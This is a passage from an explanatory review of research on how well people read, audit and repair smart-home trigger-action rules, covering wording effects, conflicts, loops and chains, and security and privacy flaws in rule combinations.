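Random guessing would get seven or eight out of 30 answers right. With IF, the students did barely better than that on the faulty rules, but they got about four-fifths of the sound ones right. A test with only sound rules would have made them look like competent reviewers. Changing the wording helped mainly with the faulty rules, which made up a third of the questions but accounted for eight of the 13 additional correct answers.

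The students' confidence was a poor indicator of their mistakes. On a scale from one to five, their average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.1 in every condition, while their accuracy ranged from 60% to 82%. They were significantly more accurate with WHEN and WHILE than with IF, but not significantly more confident.

The participants also knew the basic concepts. In a short quiz before the scenarios, all 30 correctly identified what an event was and 28 what a state was. The rules showed events in green and states in purple, so nobody had to work out which was which. Many participants still missed how the rules would behave over time.

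Zancanaro and colleagues tried to teach half of the students that the software checks the rules again and again, so a rule can fire repeatedly if its trigger is a state that stays true. On the faulty rules written with IF, seven of these 15 students answered correctly, compared with two of the 15 whose tutorial left this out. With WHEN and WHILE, the scores were ten and seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with the better wording and the fuller explanation, a third of the students got the faulty rules wrong.

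The explanation may also have had a drawback. When asked which conditions must hold before a rule can fire, four of the 15 students who had learned about the cycle answered incorrectly, while everyone in the other group was right. Zancanaro and colleagues suggest that the simpler tutorial may have taught this point better, though they note that its wording was also closer to the question's.

The experiment is limited because its participants were almost all women of about 20 and had no real system to try out. It also included only two faulty scenarios, so the 30% figure could be quite different with other faults. The gap between sound and faulty rules is more convincing because Brackenbury and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with five times as many people.

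Even a careful reader can't answer some of these questions from the rules alone, because the answers depend on which software will run the rules. Zancanaro and colleagues borrow an example from Brackenbury and colleagues, in which a rule orders a pizza if its owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop. Software that keeps checking whether the owner is within a mile will order one pizza after another, while software that reacts only when the owner crosses the one-mile line will order one pizza per crossing.

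### What "if", "when" and "while" tell a reader

The success of WHEN and WHILE suggests that word choice might prevent many misreadings. In *Language and Temporal Aspects*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023) asked 11 Italian non-programmers to complete rules for 24 everyday situations and explain their choices aloud. "As soon as" made them think of an instant, and "while" of something that lasts. "If" and "when" could suggest either. One participant took "when" to mean as soon as a man starts talking, but later said that "when it rains" described something prolonged. Another, struggling with the same word, said, "I feel like I contradict myself".

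The same three researchers then ran an experiment with 85 non-programmers, again in Italian. Andrao and colleagues published it in 2025, and Andrao's doctoral thesis, *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (2025), gives the full results. In the first task, participants chose which of two versions of a rule was the more accurate instruction. They chose "when" over "if" 63% of the time when the verb was a plain present ("it rains") and 75% of the time when it marked a beginning ("it starts to rain").

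In the second task, participants read a situation and a rule with a plain present verb, and said whether the trigger was momentary or prolonged. The percentages of correct answers varied greatly with the word that introduced the trigger:

| Word | Correct when the trigger was an event | Correct when the trigger was a state |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as | 94% | Not tested |
| If | 64% | 50% |
| When | 43% | Not tested |
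| While | Not tested | 95% |
| As long as | Not tested | 93% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With "if", participants called the trigger momentary 64% of the time when it was an event and 50% of the time when it was a state, so the word helped them very little in telling the two apart. They were less accurate with "when" than with "if", and less accurate than if they had guessed. But when the verb was in the plain present, they preferred "when" even to "as soon as", in 59% of choices. People therefore often misread the wording they found most natural.

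This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which rules with WHEN and WHILE were easier to predict than rules with IF, but those rules gave readers other clues. Their verbs marked the start or end of something, as in "WHEN it starts raining", and some rules contained both words, so readers could contrast the event with the state. In the later experiment, readers had only "when" to tell them apart. The tasks also differed, and a person can mislabel a trigger but still predict correctly that the window will close. The safest conclusion is that "when" is a weak signal that needs support from the verb or from a "while" in the same rule. The effect may also differ in English, because "when" and "as long as" don't always match the Italian "quando" and "finché".

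### Words that already have a meaning

People tend to read all these words the way they use them in ordinary speech. Someone who hears "When it rains, bring in the washing" knows to do it once per shower, and to do nothing if the washing is already indoors. The speaker doesn't have to say so, because the listener knows what the instruction is for. Software follows only its own exact definitions, so it can carry out a rule differently from how a reader understood it, even when nothing in the rule looks odd.

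The word "then" causes similar trouble. People often take it to mean "afterwards", when in a rule it means "in these conditions", as the programming researchers Pane and Myers noted in work cited by Zancanaro and colleagues. Zancanaro and colleagues also interviewed 14 other people about the scenarios. Many of them used "action" for what a person in the house does, such as entering the yard, but in these rules it means what the system does in response. One interviewee couldn't see how "it's raining" differs from "it starts raining", since the same sensor gets wet either way, but the two phrases make different rules.

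Better verbs would not fully protect the householder who asked for a cool house and easy deliveries from misreading the rules. The seven rules already use verbs that clearly mark events: the temperature "rises above" 26 °C, a message "arrives", the door "unlocks". R6 turns off the hall camera if the front door unlocks, which in everyday speech could easily mean that the camera is off only while the door is unlocked. A householder who reads R6 that way will expect the camera to come back on when R7 locks the door at 19:00, but it will stay off.

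People could easily make the mistake that Yarosh found when they read R5, which unlocks the door for deliveries. The door stays unlocked until 19:00, and if the delivery message arrives at 19:30, it stays unlocked until the following evening unless someone locks it by hand. Anyone who assumes that an automatic lock errs on the side of security will expect the door to lock again after the courier leaves. A householder could explain every word of R5 and still make this mistake, so asking whether they understand the rule would not reveal it, but asking whether the door will be locked at midnight might.

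### Where people do well

Many rules do not pose these problems. The students in Trento correctly predicted the outcome of 82% of the sound rule sets even with IF, the less helpful wording. *TAPping into mental models with blocks*, a paper on a visual programming tool, says trigger-action rules fit well with how people already think about devices that respond to their surroundings. It attributes the confusion between events and states to increasingly complex behaviours.

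People also seem to want mostly simple rules. Zancanaro and colleagues cite a collection of 1,590 smart-home programs that Ur and colleagues gathered from more than 300 online workers. Of these programs, 77.9% needed only one trigger and one action, and another 5.2% needed one trigger and several actions. If most of what people want fits into rules this small, the average reader may rarely meet one that is hard to understand by itself.

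But a household that adds simple rules one at a time can end up with a large rule program. The 77.9% figure measures how much each wish requires, not how well people would predict the combined effect of thirty such rules in one house.

A misreading can also be harmless for a long time, because the everyday meaning and the technical one often lead to the same result. In Home Assistant's example, Paulus's lights come on if he gets home after sunset. Suppose he believes they will also come on if the sun sets after he arrives. If he gets home at five every day, the lights will come on as he expects all winter, because it is already dark by then. He will discover his mistake in spring, the first time he gets home before sunset and the lights stay off.

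## Can people spot conflicts, loops and chains, and repair them?

A reviewer can read every rule correctly and still miss a fault that arises only when the rules run together. McCall and colleagues tested how well people notice and repair such faults in two online surveys of 447 US smart-home users in late 2022. In one survey, 174 people tried to state what a home should always or never do. In the other, 273 people picked out faulty rule programs and repaired them. About five in six had no background in computing, and about 60% had used automation at home. Everyone began with two practice exercises with feedback.

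### Picking out a named fault

Each person in the second survey worked on four patterns of rules. They read a definition of the pattern and an example, then chose which of four short programs contained it. Exactly one did, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For some patterns, they repeated the task with new programs. Leaving aside two patterns about privacy and trust, these were the shares of correct answers:

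| Pattern | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Different triggers, same action | 83% | – |
| Same rule with and without a condition | 83% | – |
| Several rules with the same action | 71% | 80% |
| Loop | 81% | 47% |
| Same trigger, but one rule switches off the other's condition | 57% | – |
| Action that takes time | 52% | 15% |
| Conflict | 51% | 48% |
| Chain | 37% | – |
| Chain with opposite actions | 31% | – |
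| Missing reversal | 30% | 46% |

People did best with redundant rules, which they could usually find by comparing the wording. They did much worse when they had to work out whether one rule would set off another. About 80 to 90 people judged each pattern. If 90 people all guessed, their score would usually fall between 16% and 34%, so the 31% for chains with opposite actions is not clear evidence that anyone recognised them. A score of 37% would mean that only about 16% of people recognised the chain, assuming the rest guessed evenly among the four programs.

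Many of them didn't realise this. Of the people who worked on chains, 58% called the concept easy or very easy to understand. Across all the patterns, people who found a pattern easier tended to score better, but for chains a reviewer's confidence would have been a poor guide to their score.

The scores also depended heavily on the particular program. In the first loop test, one rule copied each new Facebook status to Twitter and the other copied each new tweet to Facebook. The action of each rule reappears almost word for word as the trigger of the other, and 81% of participants found the loop. Only 47% found the loop in this program:

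- IF temperature > 70 °F WHILE A/C is off THEN turn on A/C
- IF temperature < 73 °F WHILE A/C is on THEN turn off A/C

At 71 °F, the first rule turns on the air conditioning, which lets the second turn it off, which lets the first turn it on again. This loop happens only if the software treats "temperature > 70 °F" as a state and keeps checking it. Some participants who got this wrong may have read the trigger as an event.

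Both chain programs were thermostats. One turned the air conditioning on above 78 °F and off below 73 °F. Neither rule mentions the other's trigger, so they connect only because air conditioning cools the room. The program is also a loop, since the room warms up again once the air conditioning is off. The low scores for chains are therefore mainly evidence about how well people spot connections through the physical world. In the householder's program, R5 unlocks the front door and R6 responds when the front door unlocks, so people may find that chain more easily, as they did with the chain between Facebook and Twitter.

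One program happened to be the correct answer for three different patterns. Its first rule closes the window when rain starts. Its second rule has a condition, and closes the window if someone opens it during the rain. This program was chosen by 83% of people looking for a rule with and without a condition, 80% of those looking for several rules with the same action, and only 30% of those looking for a missing reversal, although neither rule ever reopens the window. Different people answered each question, and the difficulty also depended on how plausible the other three programs seemed. Still, a gap of 50 percentage points on identical rules suggests that people find it much harder to notice that something is missing from a program than to notice what is there.

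Some of the errors probably had little to do with faults. McCall and colleagues included a harmless pattern for comparison, in which two rules have different triggers and different actions, and only 53% of participants identified it correctly. Participants may have struggled partly because they had to apply an abstract definition to a program, which householders checking their own rules would not need to do.

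### Auditing without a hint

In most other ways, an unaided audit is harder than this test. Participants knew which fault to look for and that exactly one of four programs had it. Each program had only two rules. Someone reviewing a program from an AI model doesn't know whether it has any faults, what kind or how many. They may also have to compare the new rules with dozens already installed.

The test also couldn't measure how often participants would wrongly reject sound programs in a real review. They had to name exactly one of the four programs as faulty, even if they thought that none or several were.

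Studies of spreadsheets come closer to an unaided audit, because inspectors have to search the whole sheet for errors of any kind. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that more than 1,000 participants across nine experiments found an average of 60% of the errors. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors who did not know whether their spreadsheets had any errors found 54 of 97, or 56%. Professional methods also miss errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people working alone catch 40% to 60% of errors when they inspect software, and fewer if they rush or go on too long, while groups catch 70% to 80%.

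These inspectors missed errors even though they looked at every formula or statement. Omissions were harder still to find. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* describes the detection rate for omissions as very low, especially when the spreadsheet's author has misunderstood the situation. A rule program may be easier or harder to inspect than a spreadsheet. It is usually shorter, but its faults can depend on the order and timing of events, which a spreadsheet formula seldom involves.

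In a shared home, different people may also add the two halves of a chain, each approving a rule that looks harmless without seeing the other rule. *SAFECHAIN* asked smart-home users whether they would use various rules, including some that could form chains useful to an attacker. From 79 valid responses, it concluded that many people might adopt rules with unintended chained effects. Participants liked these rules less than an ordinary comparison set, but the chance was still high that three or more people sharing a home would between them use all the rules.

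### Repairing a fault that someone else has found

For the repair tasks, McCall and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a tool had found a problem in a four-rule program. The tool showed some participants which rule was at fault, others the rule and the state of the home when the fault occurred, and the rest a full trace of the events leading up to the fault.

In one scenario, the owner wanted the door locked whenever they were out, but a rule unlocked it at seven every morning. In another, the lights were supposed to blink only for smoke but also blinked for new e-mail. Participants fixed these faults 80% and 84% of the time. In the third scenario, the temperature was never supposed to rise above 72 °F, but a rule turned off the air conditioning when a window opened. Only 53% of participants fixed this fault.

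These scores overstate how well participants could repair rules, because those who decided to change or delete a rule only had to select it, not write a corrected version. Many had also already learned from the tool which rule was at fault. In the difficult case, the faulty rule is the same as the householder's R3, which stops the air conditioning from running with a window open. Deleting it keeps the room cool but wastes electricity, so some participants may have had a good reason to hesitate.

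Giving people more information did not help them fix a faulty rule. Those who learned only which rule was at fault did best in all three scenarios (84%, 89% and 63%), but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The results were different when a rule was missing and participants had to write it themselves. One program was supposed to keep the window closed whenever it rained. It closed the window when rain began but did nothing if someone opened the window while it was already raining. Another program was supposed to prevent the temperature from staying above 75 °F for more than an hour, but it had no rule to turn on the air conditioning.

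| What the tool told participants | Wrote a correct rule for the window | Wrote a correct rule for the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | 19% | 62% |
| A rule is missing, and the state in which it is needed | 50% | 73% |
| The full trace of events | 20% | 57% |

The state in the window scenario was "user opens window and it is raining", which gives both the IF and the WHILE part of the missing rule, but half the participants who saw it still failed to write a correct rule. The full trace described the same situation as a sequence of events in which rain started, the window closed and the user then opened it. People who read the trace did no better than those who knew only that a rule was missing. A useful hint for the householder would therefore be "the front door is locked and the hall camera is still off", rather than a record of everything that happened since the courier's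 message.

People with relevant expertise also find repair difficult. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which two small groups, including ethicists and lawyers, tried to repair rules for how a system should behave. Using an existing checking tool without help from a language model, they fixed only half of the errors in 25 minutes. Two groups are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result casts doubt on whether knowing what the rules are for is enough to repair them.

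### Stating what must never happen

A person can write a property, such as "the window must never be open while it is raining", and let a machine check the rules against it instead of searching for faults themselves. Several tools provide sentences with blanks for writing such properties. In the first survey, participants were fairly good at choosing a suitable sentence: 91% chose one that could express the goal that lights blink only for smoke, and 71% did so for the goal that the lights never blink for more than half an hour.

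Filling in the blanks was much less reliable. McCall and colleagues gave each participant three goals, with a sentence for each, and had them complete it from menus. About 43 people tried each combination of goal and sentence, with these success rates:

| Sentence to complete | Windows closed when it rains | Baby's room below 73 °F at night | Dryer off during business hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| I always/never want __ | 98% | – | – |
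| __ should always/never be active | 91% | 62% | – |
| __ should always/never be active while __ | 67% | 39% | 75% |
| __ and __ should always/never occur together | 37% | 7% | – |
| Whenever __ make sure that __ | – | 0% | 57% |
| __ should only/never happen when __ | – | – | 63% |
| __ should always/never happen within __ after __ | – | – | 12% |

Participants also chose between "always" and "never", and this choice could make a correct answer impossible. Suppose the goal is that the window is closed whenever it rains, and someone writes "window closed and raining should always occur together". To a checker, this means that each must be true whenever the other is, which forbids a closed window on a dry day. The correct way to fill in the template is "window open and raining should never occur together". Of the people who chose "never" for this goal, 89% filled in the blanks correctly, while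 everyone who chose "always" failed. McCall and colleagues think the people who chose "always" read the sentence as "if it is raining, the window is closed".

Everyone who tried to use the sentence beginning "Whenever" for the baby's room failed. Its first blank takes an event, but the goal concerns a state that should last all night. Yet when participants in a separate task chose the most natural of several completed sentences, this wording was among the two most popular choices in every scenario that included it. McCall and colleagues suggest that it may be best to avoid the wording. Andrao and colleagues found a similar problem with "when", which people preferred but often misread.

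A badly stated property can be worse than none. The checker compares the program with the property as written, so it can pass a program that fails the owner's actual goal. The owner may then trust the program more than if they had never checked it.

### How far the results carry

On most tasks, neither previous use of automations nor a background in computing had a significant effect. People who had used automations before were 10 percentage points better at fixing a faulty rule, while owning more smart devices went with slightly lower success at writing properties. The researchers ran many such comparisons, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance.

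McCall and colleagues conclude that smart-home users have the skills to use tools that analyse their rules, and that the tools need clearer wording and better explanations. Depending on the pattern, 66% to 89% of participants said they would use a tool that looked for it. The repair results support this conclusion, since most people could act on a specific warning about a faulty rule, but they give much weaker support for leaving people to find the faults themselves. The researchers also concede in the slides for their talk that "examples aren't enough to understand anti-patterns".

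The survey described imaginary homes, so its success rates may not carry over to real ones. People know their own homes and routines, and have more reason to care whether the front door is locked. But they may also have many more rules, written months apart, and nobody to tell them that something is wrong.

In *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined 190 discussions on the Home Assistant forum from six months of 2022 and found that 129 were about debugging. These users had seen their automations fail in their own homes and still needed help. The figure doesn't measure how often rules fail, because people whose automations work have little reason to post. Some of the problems came from misplaced quotation marks or indentation in Home Assistant's configuration files, which a reviewer of plain if-then rules would not face.

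### Faults that people want to keep

McCall and colleagues also asked how often participants would want to avoid each pattern in their own homes. Only 41% answered "always" for conflicts, 40% for chains with opposite actions and 31% for loops. For every pattern, at least 49% said they would "rarely" or "sometimes" like to have it. That figure combines people who saw a regular use for the pattern with people who could barely imagine one, so it overstates the enthusiasm. Even so, many participants did not think the patterns should always be removed.

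They may have been right, because researchers sometimes flag harmless designs. A thermostat's two rules form a chain, but few people would want to remove a working thermostat for that reason. The two rules that close the window in the rain are an even clearer case. One part of the survey used them as an example of redundancy, which earlier research lists as an anti-pattern. But in the repair task, participants were given only the rule that closes the window when rain begins, and the natural solution was to add the other one.

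Whether a conflict is a fault can also depend on the household. In *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 197 people how satisfied they would be with different ways of settling conflicts. No approach satisfied them in every situation, and their expectations often depended on their personal values. Some conflicts are easy to settle, such as when one routine unlocks the door because of smoke and another locks it a minute later because it is nine o'clock. But a reviewer who doesn't know what the residents care about often won't be able to tell which of two conflicting rules should take priority.

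Another explanation is that participants did not see the danger. This fits the gap between the 58% who found chains easy and the 37% who identified one. It also fits an experiment by Corno and colleagues, in which 15 students with no programming experience entered 12 rules into a system that warned them when a new rule caused a problem. The students could then save or discard the rule, and had to explain their choice.

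The students discarded a rule that caused a conflict in 29 of 30 cases. This suggests that people dislike conflicts more than the 41% figure implies, at least when they see a specific one, such as two rules that turn the same lamp on and off when someone comes home. They were much more willing to keep redundant rules for the lights. Twelve of the 15 reasonably ignored a warning and kept a rule that made the kitchen lamp change colour when another rule already turned it on, and 11 of those 12 correctly explained what would happen.

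Three students kept a loop of rules without understanding that it would post the same photo again and again. One thought the rules were useful because they would save her photo in three places. Another three discarded the loop but misunderstood it, mostly because they expected the photo to appear twice rather than endlessly. Participants may therefore know what they are accepting when they tolerate redundancy, but often don't when they tolerate a loop.

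Students sometimes rejected a program correctly without finding the fault. In one conflict, locking the office door armed a camera, and arming the camera unlocked the door again. All 15 students discarded the last rule, but four of them considered only that rule when explaining why. They thought it was a bad idea to unlock a door when a camera is armed, and missed the chain that made the door unlock just after it had locked. If the last rule had looked sensible by itself, these four might have approved the program.

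Explaining a danger doesn't necessarily make people want to avoid it either. *How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* reports that users were generally unconcerned about the possible harms of their own rules, even after the researchers explained them. But many of those rules monitored relatives, friends or neighbours, possibly without their knowledge, so the rules' owners may have been unconcerned because somebody else bore the risk.

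## Which security and privacy mistakes do people overlook?

Three of the householder's seven rules affect who can get into the house. R5 unlocks the front door when a delivery message arrives, so that a courier can leave a parcel indoors. R6 turns off the hall camera when the door unlocks, so that it doesn't film residents coming home. R7 locks the door at 19:00, so that it is locked at night.

But R5 doesn't limit who can send the message. Unless the software that recognises delivery messages also checks the sender, anyone who can message the householder can unlock the door, and R6 then turns off the camera that would have recorded them. An outsider doesn't need to take over a device or learn a password, because the software is following rules the householder approved.

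The program is unsafe even if every message is genuine. A notice that a parcel will come tomorrow is still a delivery message, so it would unlock the door today. Because R7 locks the door only at 19:00, a message that arrives at 20:00 leaves it unlocked for 23 hours, including overnight.

The camera stays off even longer. R6 turns it off however the door is unlocked, so if the lock also detects a key, the camera turns off the first time a resident comes home, and no rule turns it back on. A householder who notices this could add a rule that turns the camera on when the door locks, but a message at 20:00 would still leave the door unlocked and the camera off for 23 hours.

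### Who can see it and who can cause it

Security researchers distinguish between secrecy violations, which send private information to a place where more people can see it, and integrity violations, which let someone outside a trusted group trigger an action that only the group should control. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues looked for both in 19,323 different rules that people had shared on IFTTT, which then called them recipes.

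One recipe posts every new phone photo publicly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. An owner who uses it to document a road trip and forgets to remove it afterwards could publish a photo of her passport, which would be a failure of secrecy. Another recipe changes the phone's wallpaper whenever someone posts an image in a particular Reddit forum, so anyone with a Reddit account can choose the wallpaper. This is a failure of integrity, and R5 has the same form but involves a front door instead of wallpaper.

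Surbatovich and colleagues labelled every trigger and action by who could know that it had happened and who could cause it. The secrecy labels ranged from private to public, with groups such as people in the house or online friends in between. The integrity labels ranged from events only the user could cause to events anyone could cause. A program then compared the trigger's labels with the action's labels in each recipe. It reported a secrecy violation if the action could reveal the trigger to a wider group, and an integrity violation if people who shouldn't control the action could cause the trigger. When the right label depended on something unknown, such as who could open an online folder, the researchers assigned several labels, and the result could be "maybe".

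| Type of violation | Including "maybe" | Definite only |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity only | 22.9% | 18.7% |
| Secrecy only | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Both | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| Any violation | 49.9% | 37.0% |

Popular recipes were no safer than obscure ones, so a large number of users is not a reason to trust a rule.

The researchers then judged what harm 200 randomly chosen flagged recipes could do. A little over a third of the sample seemed harmless, which suggests that roughly a third of all shared recipes, flagged or not, could plausibly cause harm. Most of the harm was personal, such as embarrassment. About 10% of the flagged recipes increased the risk of physical harm, including one that turned off the lights when the last family member left, which could show a burglar that the house was empty.

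By these labels, R5 would be a definite integrity violation if anyone can send a delivery message. R7 would pass, because outsiders can't change the time. The result for R6 would depend on who can normally turn off the camera. But the labels cover only who can start a rule and who can see its effects, not how long the effects last, so they wouldn't show that the door stays unlocked for 23 hours or that no rule turns the camera back on.

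### The same labels on rules in use

A shared recipe may have few users, and its label doesn't reflect how they have set it up. For *How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues collected 732 applets from the accounts of 28 IFTTT users, or 743 rules when each action is counted separately. An updated set of labels flagged 57% of the rules, slightly more than in the earlier study. The researchers then used each flagged rule's title and its owner's survey answers to consider what the rule could do in practice.

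Only 25 of the 269 rules with a possible secrecy violation remained a realistic concern, as did 61 of the 319 with a possible integrity violation. Some rules may be in both groups, so the total is between 61 and 86, or 8% to 12% of all the rules. These figures include many unknowns, because 40 of the 61 integrity cases started an automation in another service and the researchers could not see what it did.

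The labels differed from the owners' views partly because the owners knew their own settings. Many rules saved information to Google Drive or Dropbox, where other people might have been able to read it. When Cobb and colleagues asked about 41 such rules, every owner said nobody else had access. Other rules used the "send an email" action, which could reveal private information to anyone, but the rules' titles suggested that most of these emails went to the owner.

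Many of the integrity violations were also harmless in practice. One rule sent a text message if the US Centers for Disease Control reported a zombie outbreak. Its news feed was labeled as something outsiders might control, but the outsider in this case was a government agency. Almost two-thirds of the rules with a possible integrity violation only notified the owner or added to a record, so an outsider who triggered one might annoy the owner but could not, for example, open a door.

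Labels can also raise false alarms because they leave out numbers. *SAFECHAIN*, a paper on a checker for chains of rules, gives the example of a rule that makes a wristband vibrate if the owner misses a call while the phone's volume is zero. The phone's other rules set the volume only to 50 or 100, so the wristband never vibrates and can't reveal anything. A label that records only "phone volume affects wristband" would still flag the rule.

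Labels also miss some real problems because they don't distinguish between rooms. Cobb and colleagues describe a harmless rule that turns off some kitchen lights when someone switches off others. If the trigger were the bedroom lights, people in the kitchen could learn what someone was doing in the bedroom. The labels would flag neither rule, because they put everyone in the house in a single group.

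### What owners believed

Owners who know their applets' settings can still misjudge the risks. Of the 28 participants, 27 believed that their applets were safe and worked as expected. After the researchers explained secrecy and integrity violations, six said they would be more cautious. All six were more concerned about secrecy, but only one was also more concerned about integrity.

People may find integrity harder to think about because they have to imagine someone else using a rule they wrote for themselves. In the survey by McCall and colleagues, 48% of participants found the program with a trust problem in one test, but only 4% did in another, where guessing would have scored 25%.

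Cobb and colleagues picked some of each participant's applets and asked how they would feel if the applet contributed to a particular harm, such as damaging a device or posting private information online. In 87% of the answers, participants said they would be at least slightly upset. Their confidence therefore came from thinking that the harm was unlikely, which was probably correct for most of their rules.

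Four participants had experienced harm or unexpected behaviour, but none of it came from a secrecy or integrity violation. One man's door unlocked while he was at Disneyland, because he had just turned on his phone's location settings and the first reading placed him at home. Another participant found an unwanted post on his Facebook page and didn't know which of his applets had created it. Checking whether an outsider could control the trigger would not have prevented the door from unlocking, because the wrong location came from a trusted source, the man's own phone.

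These participants may have been better than average at avoiding trouble. They came from online forums about home automation, and 27 of the 28 were men. People who had suffered serious harm might also have stopped using IFTTT. Even a low rate per rule can matter to a household. The participants had 26 applets each on average, so a rate of 8% to 12% means about two or three risky rules per person.

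### People who never approved the rules

The owner may also be the wrong person to ask, because some rules expose other people. Cobb and colleagues counted 162 rules, or 22% of the total, that were especially likely to be triggered by other people's actions, such as opening a door or sending a message. Of these, 53 had no violation according to the labels. One participant had rules that changed a switch when any of three people's phones joined or left his Wi-Fi network, and one rule's title referred to the phone's owner as a sitter. IFTTT logs each time a rule runs, so he could have looked up when the sitter came and went, even if he never meant to monitor anyone.

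*Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs* (2025) argues that platforms for trigger-action rules need permissions that match each user's privacy preferences. This would help when one person is happy to share a step count and another is not, but it would do little for the sitter, who is not the user and may never see the settings. R6, by contrast, protects visitors from the camera by removing a protection from everyone who lives in the house.

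### When the danger lies between rules

Most of the dangers so far come from single rules, but R5 makes R6 much more dangerous. *SAFECHAIN* describes a similar case in an imaginary house. The owner wants to film everyone who comes or goes, so the rules turn on the camera before unlocking the door and turn it off after locking the door. The rules rely on the location of the owner's car and the state of an outdoor lamp. An outsider who controls both can get the door unlocked with the camera off, without controlling the lock or the camera. *SAFECHAIN* calls this privilege escalation.

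The same can happen without any devices in the home. One rule turns incoming e-mails into calendar events, and another sends payments based on calendar events. Together they can let a stranger's e-mail trigger a payment. A reviewer who sees only the second rule would have to find out who can add events to the calendar, which depends partly on the first rule.

Chains of rules can also leak information. Suppose one rule turns off the garden sprinklers when the owner comes home, and another blinks the lights when watering stops. Anyone who can see the lights can tell that the owner has arrived. To find such leaks, the checker compares two copies of a house that differ only in a private fact, such as whether anyone is home. If outsiders could ever observe a difference between the copies, the rules reveal that fact.

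In tests on random selections from 4,161 rules, the checker took less than a second to search for privilege escalation among 300 rules. Without the shortcuts that discard irrelevant rules and values, the search could take more than 15 minutes. *SAFECHAIN* also reports no false alarms, but its accuracy tests assumed that the checker had correct information about which devices an outsider controlled and how the surroundings would behave. A machine can search the combinations far faster than a person, but a person still has to specify which devices not to trust and which properties to check, such as "the door must never be unlocked while the camera is off".

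### How common these combinations are

In 2019, Wang, Datta and colleagues, in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, estimated how often rules interact badly. They collected 315,393 IFTTT applets but could not see which ones each user had switched on, so they built artificial collections of two to 60 applets, choosing popular ones more often. They checked these collections for loops, conflicts, duplicated actions and actions that undo each other, and found at least one such problem in 66% of them.

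Duplicated actions were the most common problem, and many would do little harm. Wang and colleagues also looked at people who had published applets, assuming each person used all of their own applets. About one in five of those with at least ten applets had a problem other than duplicated actions. Both figures count possible interactions, including some that a user's settings would prevent. They are evidence that bad combinations are easy to create, but they don't measure how many homes have one.

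Some combinations weakened a protection without an outsider's help. One applet armed a burglar alarm when the owner's phone entered an area, and another turned off the phone's Wi-Fi when it entered an area. If both used the same area, the second could cut the phone's connection before IFTTT received the signal to arm the alarm. A reviewer could easily assume the Wi-Fi rule was just meant to save battery.

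Existing rules can also make a new rule's conditions pointless. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one rule opens the window above 30 °C, but only during the day and when the owner is home. If an older rule opens the window above 30 °C without any other conditions, the window will still open at night or when the house is empty. They call this a condition bypass. They could not measure how common it was because IFTTT does not publish the conditions in its applets. Someone who approves the new rule because its conditions are sensible may not know that the older one exists.

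### Connections through the air

Physical connections between rules seem much rarer than direct ones, at least on IFTTT. Wang and colleagues found that 64.8% of the applets could directly trigger another applet, while only 3.2% could trigger one through the surroundings, for example by changing the temperature. But IFTTT includes many online services that don't affect a room, so the 3.2% figure probably understates the problem for a home full of heaters, lamps and windows.

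*Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for physical connections among 60 official SmartThings apps and found 99 possible problems. Sixty apps form 1,770 pairs, so at most about one pair in 18 had a problem, and few homes would run all 60 apps. The study included cases where one app sets off another and cases where two apps affect the same thing, such as an air conditioner cooling a room while an open window lets in hot air.

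The researchers used GPT-4, an older AI model, to work out what each app would affect. It was right for 93.3% of the apps when they left out the effects of doors and windows, and for 83.3% when it also had to recognise that doors and windows affect temperature, humidity and light. It did well on a device's main purpose but poorly on side effects, such as an air conditioner making noise and drying the air. Newer models may do better, but a human reviewer could also miss these side effects, since people usually think of a device in terms of what they bought it for.

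R2 is a security risk of this kind. It opens the window when the temperature rises above 26 °C, whether or not anyone is home, so anything that heats the room enough can open the window. Whether the window then stays open depends on whether the software runs R1 or R2 first. The householder can't see that order, but on a hot afternoon when everyone is out, it could leave the window open to a burglar.

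Residents can also create dangerous combinations by operating devices manually. In *From Ideal to Real* (2026), by Li, Ban and colleagues, language models simulate residents who switch devices on and off in a simulated home, while software checks for violations of ten properties. R2 could violate one of these, which requires the window to be closed when everyone is away. The English version of another property mistakenly requires the humidifier to be on when humidity is above the threshold, while the formal version correctly uses "below". A reviewer who read only the English would approve a different property from the one the software checks.

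### What the text leaves out

Rule editors have done little to warn people about these problems. In January 2019, Palekar and colleagues tested whether eight commercial products allowed nine classes of error. The table shows how many products allowed each error without any safeguard and how many deliberately blocked it. The remaining products lacked a feature needed for the error to occur.

| Error | Allowed without a safeguard | Deliberately blocked |
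|---|---|---|
| Missing reversal | 8 | 0 |
| Conflict | 8 | 0 |
| Secrecy violation | 8 | 0 |
| Integrity violation | 7 | 0 |
| Chain | 6 | 0 |
| Missing action | 6 | 0 |
| Missing trigger | 3 | 0 |
| Two events joined by "and" | 0 | 2 |
| Two states joined by "and" | 0 | 2 |

The only errors that any product blocked were the two that software can recognise by logic alone. Products may have improved since 2019, but software still can't tell from a rule whether someone wants a photo to be public. Users would also tire of warnings about every possible leak. If half of all rules set off a warning and most were false alarms, users would soon learn to dismiss them.

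A reviewer lacks the same information. To judge R5, the householder needs to know which senders and messages count, and that depends on the settings of the service that receives the messages. To judge a rule that saves photos to a folder, they need to know who can open the folder now and whether someone might share it next month. The householder approves the rule's text, but other people can change the settings that make it safe.

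The list of rules may also be incomplete. A home can have some rules in a light switch's app and others in a voice assistant, and Palekar and colleagues point out that no single platform then has access to them all. R5 is much less dangerous if another app already locks the front door five minutes after it opens, and R7 offers little protection if another app unlocks the door at 19:05.

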